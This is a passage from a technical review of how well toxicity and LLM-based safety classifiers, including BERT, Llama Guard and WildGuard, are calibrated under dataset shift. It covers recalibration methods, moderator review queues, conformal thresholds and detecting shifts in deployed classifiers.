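| AUROC for toxicity | 0.973 | 0.780 | worse |
| AUPRC for toxicity | 0.802 | 0.669 | worse |
| AUPRC for its own errors | 0.405 | 0.358 | worse |
| AUROC for its own errors | 0.923 | 0.941 | better |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 96.3% | better |
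| ECE | 0.025 | 0.013 | better |
| Brier score | 0.055 | 0.025 | better |

The classifier is much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones on news sites than on Wikipedia, as the fall in AUROC shows, even though the last three rows alone make it look better. A change in prevalence alone would not affect the AUROC, so the texts or the standard of judgement must have changed too.

The fall may look larger than it really was. An AUPRC of 0.669 when only 2.5% of comments are toxic means that about two thirds of the toxic comments, or more, were near the top of the ranking. Even if the classifier had ranked the rest at random, the AUROC would have been about 0.83. To get 0.78, the remaining third would have to score below most harmless comments. Another possible explanation is that the software rounded very low scores and counted them as ties. (The paper's text puts the drop at about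 0.28, but the figures in its table give 0.19.)

### Why the Brier score improved

Kivlichan and colleagues correctly attribute the better accuracy and Brier score to class imbalance. But they also say that toxic comments are "slightly less rare" in Civil Comments, which contradicts their own counts (9.6% toxic on Wikipedia and 2.5% in Civil Comments).

The calculation below, which is not in the paper, uses these counts to compare the model with two classifiers that ignore the text. The first gives every comment a score equal to the prevalence π, so its Brier score is π(1 − π). The second labels every comment "non-toxic". The calculation assumes that the test comments have the same prevalence as the full datasets.

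| | Wikipedia | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, BERT | 0.0548 | 0.0246 |
| Brier score, prevalence for every comment | 0.0865 | 0.0245 |
| Accuracy, BERT | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy, always "non-toxic" | 90.4% | 97.5% |

BERT's Brier score is 37% lower than that of the constant score on Wikipedia, but no lower on Civil Comments. The Brier score halved because the task became easier for any classifier that gives low scores, including one that assigns every comment the same low score. In terms of the three-part formula from the first section, BERT's scores still separate the two classes somewhat on Civil Comments, but their miscalibration cancels the benefit.

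The accuracy also reveals something about the comments BERT flags, meaning those it scores above 0.5. Out of 10,000 Civil Comments, about 252 are toxic and BERT gets 372 wrong. If it catches t of the toxic comments, it misses 252 − t, so the number of harmless comments it flags is

372 − (252 − t) = 120 + t

BERT's wrong flags therefore outnumber its correct ones by 120, no matter how many toxic comments it catches. Even if it caught all 252, only 40% of its flags would be correct. By the same calculation, at least 55% of its flags on Wikipedia are correct.

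The flagged comments all have scores above 0.5, but at most 40% of them are toxic, so their scores are at least 10 percentage points too high on average. This barely raises the ECE because at most 6% of the comments are flagged. Most of the unflagged comments are harmless and have scores near 0, and such comments make up a larger share of Civil Comments than of Wikipedia.

Average conformal coverage would have been misleading in the same way. Kivlichan and colleagues didn't test prediction sets, but their accuracy figures are enough to estimate coverage for one target. If a site calibrated on Wikipedia with a target of 92.3%, BERT's accuracy there, the threshold would be about 0.5 and nearly every set would contain only the predicted label. On Civil Comments, about 96.3% of these sets would contain the true label. Coverage would be above the target even though most of the sets containing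 only "toxic" would be wrong.

### Text or labels

The benchmark can't show how much of the damage comes from unfamiliar text and how much from different labels. Kivlichan and colleagues use a stricter cut-off that labels 2.5% of Civil Comments as toxic, instead of the usual 8%. Roughly 5% of the comments therefore count as harmless even though at least half the raters called them toxic. BERT learned from Wikipedia labels, which require only a simple majority, so many of its "wrong" flags could be comments of this kind.

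*xList-Hate* (2026) reviews tests of hate speech detection across datasets and also describes substantial drops in performance. It attributes them partly to classifiers that learn which words go with which label in one dataset, and partly to datasets that define hate speech differently. Only the first cause is a fault in the classifier. A site can separate the two by having its moderators relabel a sample of the flagged comments under its own rules.

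### Does the classifier still know when it is wrong?

Kivlichan and colleagues interpret the fall in BERT's AUPRC for errors, from 0.405 on Wikipedia to 0.358 on Civil Comments, as a loss of calibration quality. But this measure depends on how common errors are. A random ranking would have an AUPRC equal to the error rate, which is 7.7% on Wikipedia and 3.7% on Civil Comments. BERT's AUPRC is about 5 times that of a random ranking on Wikipedia and nearly 10 times on Civil Comments. Its AUROC for errors, which doesn't depend on the error rate in this way, was higher on Civil Comments than on Wikipedia.

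So the experiment doesn't clearly show that BERT's uncertainty scores became worse at identifying its errors. The AUROC is also biased here, because Civil Comments has more easy, harmless comments, which BERT labels correctly with low uncertainty. The AUPRC is still more useful for planning a review queue, because moderators find fewer errors per comment reviewed when errors are rarer.

### Five methods and two losses

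The benchmark compares the plain model with four of the methods described earlier: Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, SNGP and an ensemble of SNGP models. It also trains each of them with focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by a power of one minus the probability of the true label. With an exponent of 2, a comment whose true label has a probability of 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual loss, while one at 0.5 counts for 25%. This concentrates training on difficult comments, which is meant to help when most comments are harmless and easy to classify.

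The table gives results on Civil Comments for all five methods with cross-entropy and for three of them with focal loss.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUPRC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.780 | 96.3% | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.358 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.781 | 96.7% | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.371 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.785 | 96.3% | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.348 |
| SNGP | 0.770 | 96.4% | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
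| SNGP ensemble | 0.775 | 96.3% | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
| Plain BERT, focal loss | 0.801 | 98.0% | 0.197 | 0.038 | 0.302 |
| Deep ensemble, focal loss | 0.804 | 98.0% | 0.200 | 0.038 | 0.304 |
| SNGP, focal loss | 0.800 | 97.8% | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.318 |

With cross-entropy, the choice of method affected AUROC far less than the change of source. The five methods' AUROCs differ by at most 0.015, but they are about 0.19 lower than on Wikipedia. Using ten BERT models instead of one raised the AUROC by only 0.005. SNGP, which is designed to detect unfamiliar text, had the lowest AUROC of the five but also the lowest ECE.

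Focal loss raised the AUROC by about 0.02 and lifted accuracy slightly above the 97.5% that a model would get by always answering "non-toxic". But it made the plain model's calibration much worse. The ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.149 even on Wikipedia, so most of the problem existed before the change of source. The model's scores were too close to 0.5, both above and below it, probably because focal loss falls very little as the model becomes more confident in a correct answer. A temperature below 1 might correct much of this, but the benchmark includes no recalibration. SNGP largely avoided the problem.

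Kivlichan and colleagues also conclude that focal loss makes uncertainty less reliable, because the AUPRC for errors was lower with it. That comparison is again unfair, because the plain model's error rate was 2.1% with focal loss and 3.7% without it. The plain model's AUROC for errors was slightly higher with focal loss (0.944 compared with 0.941). The ECE and the Brier score are better evidence that focal loss does harm.

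### Which comments to send to a person

Kivlichan and colleagues then simulated infallible moderators who review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. They measured review efficiency (the share of reviewed comments that the classifier had got wrong) and the combined accuracy of the classifier and moderators.

Plain BERT misclassifies about 3,720 of 100,000 Civil Comments. If half of the comments they review are misclassified, moderators have to review about 2,400 just to match the accuracy of a system that labels every comment harmless.

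That comparison is a reason not to rely on accuracy, since a system that calls every comment harmless catches no abuse. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer a collaborative AUROC. For each threshold, they replace the classifier's decisions on the reviewed comments with the correct labels, then compute the area under the ROC curve as usual.

By this measure, sending moderators the most uncertain comments was better than sending them those with the highest toxicity scores, on both datasets and for every share of comments reviewed. Overall, it raised the collaborative AUROC by about 0.01, the collaborative AUPRC by about 0.05, and review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On Wikipedia, changing the queue helped more than any change to the model. On Civil Comments, focal loss also gave a large improvement, and the best system combined it with a deep ensemble and the uncertainty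 queue.

The advantage is less consistent if the aim is to catch as many errors as possible. On Wikipedia, the uncertainty queue caught more errors than the toxicity queue until moderators had reviewed about 15% of comments. On Civil Comments, the toxicity queue overtook it after they had reviewed about 2%.

The calculation above suggests why. If BERT catches two thirds of the 252 toxic comments in 10,000, it makes 288 wrong flags and misses 84 toxic comments. A toxicity queue reaches all the wrong flags after 456 comments, or 4.6% of the total. The first comments in that queue are mostly correctly flagged, so the queue does badly when moderators can review only a few.

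The better queue also depends on whether the site can remove comments without a moderator. An uncertainty queue is meant for sites that automatically remove the highest-scoring comments. If only a person may remove a comment, the queue has to include those comments too, and Kivlichan and colleagues suggest mixing them with the uncertain ones. Real moderators would probably gain less from the uncertainty queue than simulated ones, because people often disagree about comments scored near 0.5.

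### Other text classifiers

By 2021, researchers already knew that calibration could fail on new data. Moreo cites Ovadia and colleagues' *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (2019) for the finding that corrections fitted on the original data become unreliable when the data changes. Desai and Durrett reported more encouraging results in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020). They tested BERT and the similar RoBERTa on sentence inference, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning, and found that both were much better calibrated on data from other sources than older networks without pre-training. Temperature scaling improved calibration on the original source, while training the models to be less certain helped on new ones.

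Pre-trained models can still fail badly on data from another source. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four such models to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress, then tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. The table gives the range over the four models, including one whose earlier training included data from the Reddit set.

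| Test data | AUROC | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 0.98–0.99 | 93–94% | 0.056–0.060 |
| Reddit | 0.64–0.70 | 75–79% | 0.196–0.229 |
| Twitter | 0.60–0.61 | 41–47% | 0.499–0.542 |

On Twitter, BERT was right 46% of the time, compared with 44% for always answering "normal". Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.506, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97%.

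As in the toxicity benchmark, the ranking became much worse, but here the ECE rose instead of falling. The difference is probably due to the mix of classes. The move to Civil Comments increased the share of harmless comments, which BERT already labelled correctly with high confidence. In the mental-health data, 57% of the original posts were labelled depression, compared with 30% of the tweets. The direction of the change in ECE therefore depends partly on whether the new source has a larger share of cases that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence.

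The labels also explain some of the failure. The Reddit and Twitter sets are labelled by emotion, and Pall and Yadav converted these labels by rule, changing anger to stress and fear to anxiety. An angry tweet about a football match therefore counts as stress, and a model that classifies it as normal is marked wrong. The original posts are also longer, averaging 118 words, compared with 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter.

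*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) isolated the effect of prevalence by resampling labelled test sets, including HateXplain, so that only the class shares changed. In the moderate setting, the share of hate speech in HateXplain, normally about 31%, varied with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points.

A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, had an ECE of 0.141 on HateXplain before any shift. When it was at least 90% confident in a label, the label was correct only 84% of the time. Under extreme shifts, where a single class often makes up most of the sample, its ECE rose by 0.007 on average. Iqbal and colleagues also set a confidence cut-off meant to keep 80% of posts. DeBERTa's error rate on the posts it kept from HateXplain was 22% before any shift. Moderate shifts changed its error rate on kept posts by at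 most 0.3 percentage points on average on any of the five datasets.

This suggests that much of the damage from moving between real sources comes from changes in the texts and labels. But these results are averages over many random shifts, so increases and decreases partly cancel out, while a site undergoes only one shift. HateXplain's three classes are also far more balanced than toxic and harmless comments on a news site.

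### Recalibrating after the move

A site that has no labeled texts can try a correction that uses only its unlabeled ones. Moreo compared such methods by training BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on one set of reviews (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp) and testing them on mixtures with a growing share of reviews from another. Half the reviews in each dataset are positive, so the prevalence of positive reviews stayed roughly the same while the texts changed.

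None of four published calibration methods designed for shifted data did better overall than Platt scaling fitted only on the original source. However, three of them consistently beat it when models trained on Yelp's business reviews were applied to film reviews, the largest change of topic. The best overall were methods Moreo adapted from two related tasks, estimating prevalence and predicting a classifier's accuracy.

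But when Moreo changed only the prevalence, using ten datasets of numerical features, all four methods beat Platt scaling. Repeated prior correction, combined with a calibration step on the original data, did best. These corrections work when the shift is the kind they assume. The texts, prevalence and labels all change at once when a detector moves from Wikipedia to a news site, so neither result carries over directly.

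Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on images in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, training 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in the data, such as new hospital scanners. They also found that methods designed for shift were not reliably better than simple ones, and that better calibration on new data often meant worse calibration on the original data. Ensembles were among the most effective methods, especially when the researchers calibrated each model before averaging. In the toxicity benchmark, however, an ensemble of uncalibrated models didn't improve the ECE on Civil Comments.

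Ordinary temperature scaling is a weak remedy if the site fits it on old data. Iqbal and colleagues tested seven systems on five datasets, and in 31 of the 35 cases shift raised the ECE more after temperature scaling than with the raw probabilities. The scaled probabilities could still be better overall, since they often started from a lower ECE. On HateXplain and a set of financial news, the best method in 13 of 14 cases was a temperature with a separate offset for each class, followed by prior correction. Most of its gain came from correcting errors that existed before the shift.

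Recalibration also changes which comments pass a fixed cut-off. *UAT-LITE* (2026) tested text classifiers on four datasets from other sources and found that temperature scaling generally lowered the ECE but left far fewer texts above a high confidence threshold. If a site acts automatically on comments scored above 0.9, a temperature of 2 means that a comment needs an original score of about 0.99 to pass. The site's automatic decisions may become more accurate, but many more comments go to moderators. If the site lowers its cut-off to keep the moderators' workload the same, it will automatically act on the same comments as before.

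A site that can label some of its own comments has to decide whether to use them for recalibration or for further training. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, using six ready-made hate-speech models on 14 datasets. They measured the improvement in decisions that take the harm from errors into account, and found that the ECE was a very poor predictor of it.

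The reason is that miscalibration costs nothing unless it changes a decision. Suppose the comments with a given score are toxic with frequency c, and t is the probability above which removal is the better choice. The extra cost per comment is

(cost of a wrong removal + cost of a missed toxic comment) × |c − t|

if the score and c are on opposite sides of t, and zero otherwise. In the first section's example, a wrong removal costs 4, a missed toxic comment costs 1, and t is 0.8. If 85% of the comments scored 0.95 are toxic, the score is 10 points too high, but the site is still right to remove them. If 75% of those scored 0.82 are toxic, the error is only 7 points, but each removal costs an extra 5 × 0.05 = 0.25.

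Isotonic regression gave the largest gains of the five recalibration methods tested and was at least ten times faster than the others. But any correction that uses only the score is limited, because it must treat all comments with the same score alike. In the earlier example, plain insults and sarcastic remarks all scored 0.8, but only 60% of the sarcastic remarks were toxic. Removing a sarcastic remark results in an average loss of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, compared with 0.6 for leaving it up, so a site that removes every comment scored 0.8 incurs an extra loss of 1.0 for each sarcastic remark.

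The site has to use the text again to separate the two kinds of comment. Perez-Lebel and colleagues did this by retraining the classifier's last layer, or by training decision trees on the classifier's score and its summary of the text. Both methods gave larger gains than recalibration, although one version of the trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Recalibrating separately within groups of similar texts took less computation but gave smaller gains.

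Pall and Yadav made a similar comparison with 625 labelled comments from Reddit and 286 labelled tweets. Temperature scaling on these labels reduced the ECE by 88% on average but left the AUROC almost unchanged, so the models still distinguished the classes poorly. Training the models further on the same labels raised the AUROC by an average of 0.216.

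## Language models used as safety classifiers

Most of the classifiers in the previous sections are networks of about BERT's size with a final layer that outputs a score. Many newer systems use a large language model that outputs its verdict as text. Some of these are guard models, which developers train to check users' prompts to a chatbot and its responses. Others are general-purpose models that a site instructs to act as moderators. The tests below cover harmful content involving weapons, fraud and self-harm as well as hate and harassment, so their results apply only partly to toxic comments.

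### From a verdict to a probability

Llama Guard, from Meta, reads an instruction, a list of forbidden categories and a conversation. It then writes either "safe" or "unsafe" and a category. Before it writes each word or piece of a word, a language model computes a logit for everything in its vocabulary. Researchers take the logits of the two possible verdicts and ignore the rest:

p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

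The score is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, so logits of 20 and 17 give 0.95. Temperature scaling applies to this difference just as it does to BERT's single logit.

The score depends only on the relative probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe". If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 3%, "safe" 1% and all other words 96%, the score is 0.75, even though the model was unlikely to write either word.

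Like BERT, guards can become overconfident because training keeps widening the gap between the two logits even after the verdicts are right. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that the verdict format adds to the problem, because all the training feedback concerns one word, which a guard can often get right by reacting to a few suspicious phrases. They revealed prompts to several guards a tenth at a time, and the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when one such phrase appeared.

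### Nine guards on twelve benchmarks

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of guards' calibration in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They evaluated nine open guards on 12 benchmarks, using the version of the ECE that compares confidence with accuracy. The table gives averages over seven sets of prompts and four sets of responses. Three of the guards judge only responses.

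| Guard | ECE, prompts | ECE, responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.227 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.232 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.240 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.194 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.188 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 0.280 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 0.178 |
| MD-Judge | – | 0.114 |

Even the best averages are far above the 0.025 that BERT reached on Wikipedia comments, although those comments were mostly harmless and easy to classify. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence.

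Underconfidence also contributes to Llama Guard's calibration error. On one benchmark of 100 harmful prompts, it caught 87 but had an ECE of 0.326. The 13 misses can account for at most 0.13 of that, so the rest must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. On 239 harmful prompts from another benchmark, it missed half and had an ECE of 0.681, which is possible only if its confidence averaged at least 86% on the prompts it missed and at most 64% on those it caught.

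Calibration was generally worse on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially when the guards judged the prompts rather than the responses. Liu and colleagues also found that the guards' calibration on responses to these prompts varied with the model that wrote the responses. Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on those from Solar. HarmBench-Mistral's ranged from 0.030 on Qwen's responses to 0.301 on Solar's.

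Each of these groups has only 33 to 69 responses. By the noise formula from the section on groups, with 8 bins, 50 responses and v = 0.1, chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.10. The largest differences are too big to be explained by chance alone, but many of the smaller ones could be noise. Liu and colleagues suspect that some guards learned from the responses of too few models. The three guards they describe as trained on more varied responses had lower average ECEs here (0.19 to 0.20) than the Llama Guard and Aegis models (0.25 to 0.32).

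Most guard models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because those models had refused clearly and clear refusals are easy to judge. A site that changes its chatbot can therefore change its guard's calibration, even if it keeps the same guard.

### Judging the prompt instead of the response

A guard model that classifies a response also receives the prompt, which can affect the classification. Liu and colleagues replaced each response with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average 63% probability of being safe when the prompt was safe, but only 16% when it was unsafe.

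Lek and colleagues ran a similar test with 250 real, safe responses, pairing each with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. The increase was close to zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses.

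If a guard model flags a refusal because the question was harmful, its score predicts the label of the question rather than the response. The same score can then indicate either a harmful question or a harmful response, and calibration cannot separate the two cases by adjusting the score alone.

### What three corrections repaired

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that leave the guard unchanged. One was temperature scaling, which they fitted on XSTest and applied to all the other benchmarks. It lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, but usually by only 0.02 or 0.03. The ECE of MD-Judge, the best calibrated guard before scaling, rose from 0.114 to 0.145.

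Temperature scaling worked better when the researchers fitted it on 100 labelled examples from the training half of the dataset they were testing. This lowered Llama Guard's expected calibration error on WildGuard's prompts from 0.286 to 0.199, while the temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it to 0.260.

The remaining error is large because the same temperature is applied to both verdicts. Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts in this set and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. These rates imply that about 33% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong, compared with 7% of its "unsafe" verdicts. Its confidence in "safe" therefore needs a much larger reduction than its confidence in "unsafe", which would require an offset like the one in Platt scaling.

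Contextual calibration finds an offset for a guard model's scores without labeled data. It gives the guard an empty input, such as a space, and divides each verdict's probability on a real prompt by that verdict's probability on the empty input. Llama Guard 2 gave a space a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the correction adds 4.5 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every prompt. A prompt that scored 0.02 for "unsafe" then scores 0.65.

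Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for most guard models when they classify prompts. But two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so any correction that moves scores toward "unsafe" is likely to help on them. The last two columns of the table exclude those two benchmarks.

| Guard | All seven, original | All seven, corrected | Five mixed sets, original | Five mixed sets, corrected |
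|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.178 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.199 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.217 | 0.197 | 0.152 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.157 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.241 | 0.181 | 0.337 |

On the mixed sets, contextual calibration helped only two of the six guards. WildGuard, the clearest example of the problem, rated a single space character 99.5% safe, so after the correction it flags any prompt whose original unsafe score was above 0.005. Its ECE fell almost to zero on the two harmful-only benchmarks but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. On responses, contextual calibration made seven of the nine guards worse.

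Batch calibration replaces the empty input with the guard's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled texts. This works poorly when one class dominates the batch. On the 239 harmful prompts, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 0.063 to 0.306, because the correction treats a high average score as bias even when every prompt is harmful. On a news site where 2.5% of comments are toxic, it would instead push scores up. If the average score there were 0.05, a comment scoring 0.05 would move to 0.5.

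### Guards from 2025 and 2026

Newer guards are not consistently better calibrated. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards, including one of their own, on seven benchmarks that they had kept out of its training. The table gives average results for eight of the guards.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |
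| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.404 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.353 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.502 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on all three measures. Its cross-entropy is more than twice the 0.693 it would get by scoring every text 0.5, but its Brier score is much better than the 0.25 it would get that way. A few extremely confident mistakes can cause this, because a harmful text scored at 0.000001 adds 13.8 to the total cross-entropy but only 1 to the total squared error.

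Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard also have opposite weaknesses that the averages don't show. One of the seven benchmarks contains only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. On that benchmark, the ECE was 0.075 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.238 for WildGuard. On BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses, it was 0.266 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.127 for WildGuard.

These values aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. The two studies share several guards and benchmarks, but Lek and colleagues report much lower ECEs for them. On ToxicChat, for example, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.198 for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues report 0.080. The studies may have used different instructions, dataset versions or bins.

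LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, scores a text by hiding some of its words and measuring how well it can fill them in, first with the text labeled safe and then with it labeled unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit. By default, the model uses three random choices of hidden words per label, so it needs more computation than a guard that predicts a one-word verdict. Using several choices instead of one improved its ECE on validation data.

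The researchers credit this approach for the better calibration. But when they made the same network predict a verdict directly, they compared only its ranking and F1 score, not its calibration, so the improvement could also come from the training data or the averaging.

LLaDA-Guard's score assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common, as they were in its training data. If 2.5% of texts were harmful, Bayes' rule would reduce a calibrated score of 0.9 to 0.19. The same correction applies to any guard calibrated on a balanced benchmark.

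Another approach is to make verdicts less sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased chatbot responses and ran six guards on every version. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the responses that a guard had confidently called unsafe, depending on the guard, and for less than 1% of those it had confidently called safe. Percentages such as 50, 60 and 75 suggest that the guards confidently called few responses unsafe. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since a small language model both wrote and checked them.

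The researchers then trained each guard to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores, without new human labels. This lowered the ECE by up to 40%, about as much as temperature scaling did, plausibly because extreme scores often depend on particular words and training on a shared target makes them less extreme.

*ProbGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained specifically to estimate calibrated risk early in a response. The researchers measured its expected calibration error (ECE) against a target they built from language models' output distributions, so a low ECE wouldn't by itself mean that the guard's scores match human judgements.

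### General-purpose models as moderators

A general-purpose model needs no training as a guard, but its scores depend heavily on how a site asks the question. Hu compared six such models with four guard models on the same items, about half of them harmful. Each general-purpose model chose between A, to flag the text, and B, not to flag it. The score is the relative weight the model gave the two letters.

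| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models, average | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
| Aegis | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |

The guards were better calibrated, although WildGuard and Aegis had each trained on data that overlaps with one benchmark. Without those benchmarks, the guards' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13. ShieldGemma's rules cover only four types of harm, which helps explain its many misses.

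The general-purpose models were so overconfident that their best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9 reduces a score of 0.9999 to 0.74. Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of harmless texts and still had an ECE of 0.118 after temperature scaling, because a temperature can't correct a bias toward one answer.

Hu also reports the ECE separately by class, and Llama 3.1 has an ECE of 0.03 on harmful texts and 0.73 on harmless ones. These figures show the direction of the model's errors but not its calibration within each class. If a perfectly calibrated model scores some texts 0.8, every harmful text among them counts as a correct verdict with 80% confidence, so the model appears underconfident on those harmful texts.

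The order of the options mattered too. When Hu swapped the two letters, the share of immoral actions that OLMo 2 missed in one benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. A temperature or conformal threshold fitted with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even if the model and the texts stay the same.

Sites can also ask the model to state its confidence. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), training on human preferences may harm the calibration of a model's output probabilities, and stated confidence can be more reliable. In Hu's test, stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 had a lower ECE for all six models but was worse at ranking their errors. A model with a lower ECE than another can also be worse at ranking its errors. OLMo 2 had nearly the lowest ECE of the six, but sending the half of its answers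 with the lowest confidence to a person reduced the error rate on the rest only from 32% to 25%. Gemma 2 had a higher ECE, but the same step reduced its error rate from 17% to 8%.

Stated scores also take few distinct values, which limits where a site can set a threshold. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, although the emails to be caught also included ordinary spam. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude gave 11 different answers and GPT-4o gave 10. The study aimed to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails and compared an ordinary threshold, chosen on validation data, with a conformal one based on 2,000 legitimate emails.

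| Model | Legitimate flagged, ordinary | Legitimate flagged, conformal | Phishing or spam caught, ordinary | Phishing or spam caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling changed none of the ordinary results because it never reorders scores. Bista and colleagues attribute this to the coarse scores, but the results for BERT, which gave 1,176 different scores, didn't change either. Coarse scores do limit where the threshold can go, because it has to include all the emails that share a score or none of them. GPT-4o's conformal threshold had to leave out a large group to stay below 1%. Averaging three randomised runs of GPT-4o gave 105 different scores, and the conformal threshold then caught 73%.

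The ordinary threshold's 4% for Claude probably also comes from ties. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, far too many for a true rate of 4% to look like 1% by chance. The conformal threshold handled ties correctly, but its guarantee applies only to emails from the same source.

### Noticing a change without labels

A site that uses a safety classifier for months also needs to detect when the classifier's inputs change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether the classifier's scores alone are enough to detect this. It used four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller DeBERTa networks, one of which began as the moderation model Text-Moderation.

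The monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For every possible threshold, it calculates the share of scores in each group that are at or below that threshold. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 90% of the early scores but 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a level it rarely reached in 50 streams without a change.

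Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets. The sets were paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, jailbreak prompts from public collections, and prompts with machine-optimised endings. There were 800 runs in total, using 20 random seeds and two window sizes.

In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the smaller window, the average delay was 39.7 inputs. The monitor never missed a change, so all the failures were false alarms. The delay varied with the combination of classifier and shift. Detecting paraphrases took about 28 inputs with the ordinary DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, while detecting Singlish took 94 with Llama Guard.

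These streams make detection easy because they switch abruptly from only harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor may be reacting to the larger share of harmful prompts rather than to new wording. Leong states that the test measures whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss in accuracy. Two of the shifted sets also had flaws. Some of the paraphrases were refusals by the model asked to write them, and the software cut the long texts so short that two thirds contained no harmful passage. The jailbreak set is labeled "temporal" in the study but isn't divided by date.

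A gradual change would be much harder to detect. If a new kind of comment makes up 10% of a site's traffic, it can change the statistic by only about 0.1, and two groups of 100 scores often differ that much by chance.

Harmless prompts can also trigger alarms when they are varied. When Leong monitored DeBERTa on a harmless mixture of chat, code, creative writing and other prompts, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on a sample of the same mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. A site should therefore set the threshold on a sample of its own traffic that includes the normal variation.

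### How weighted conformal prediction failed

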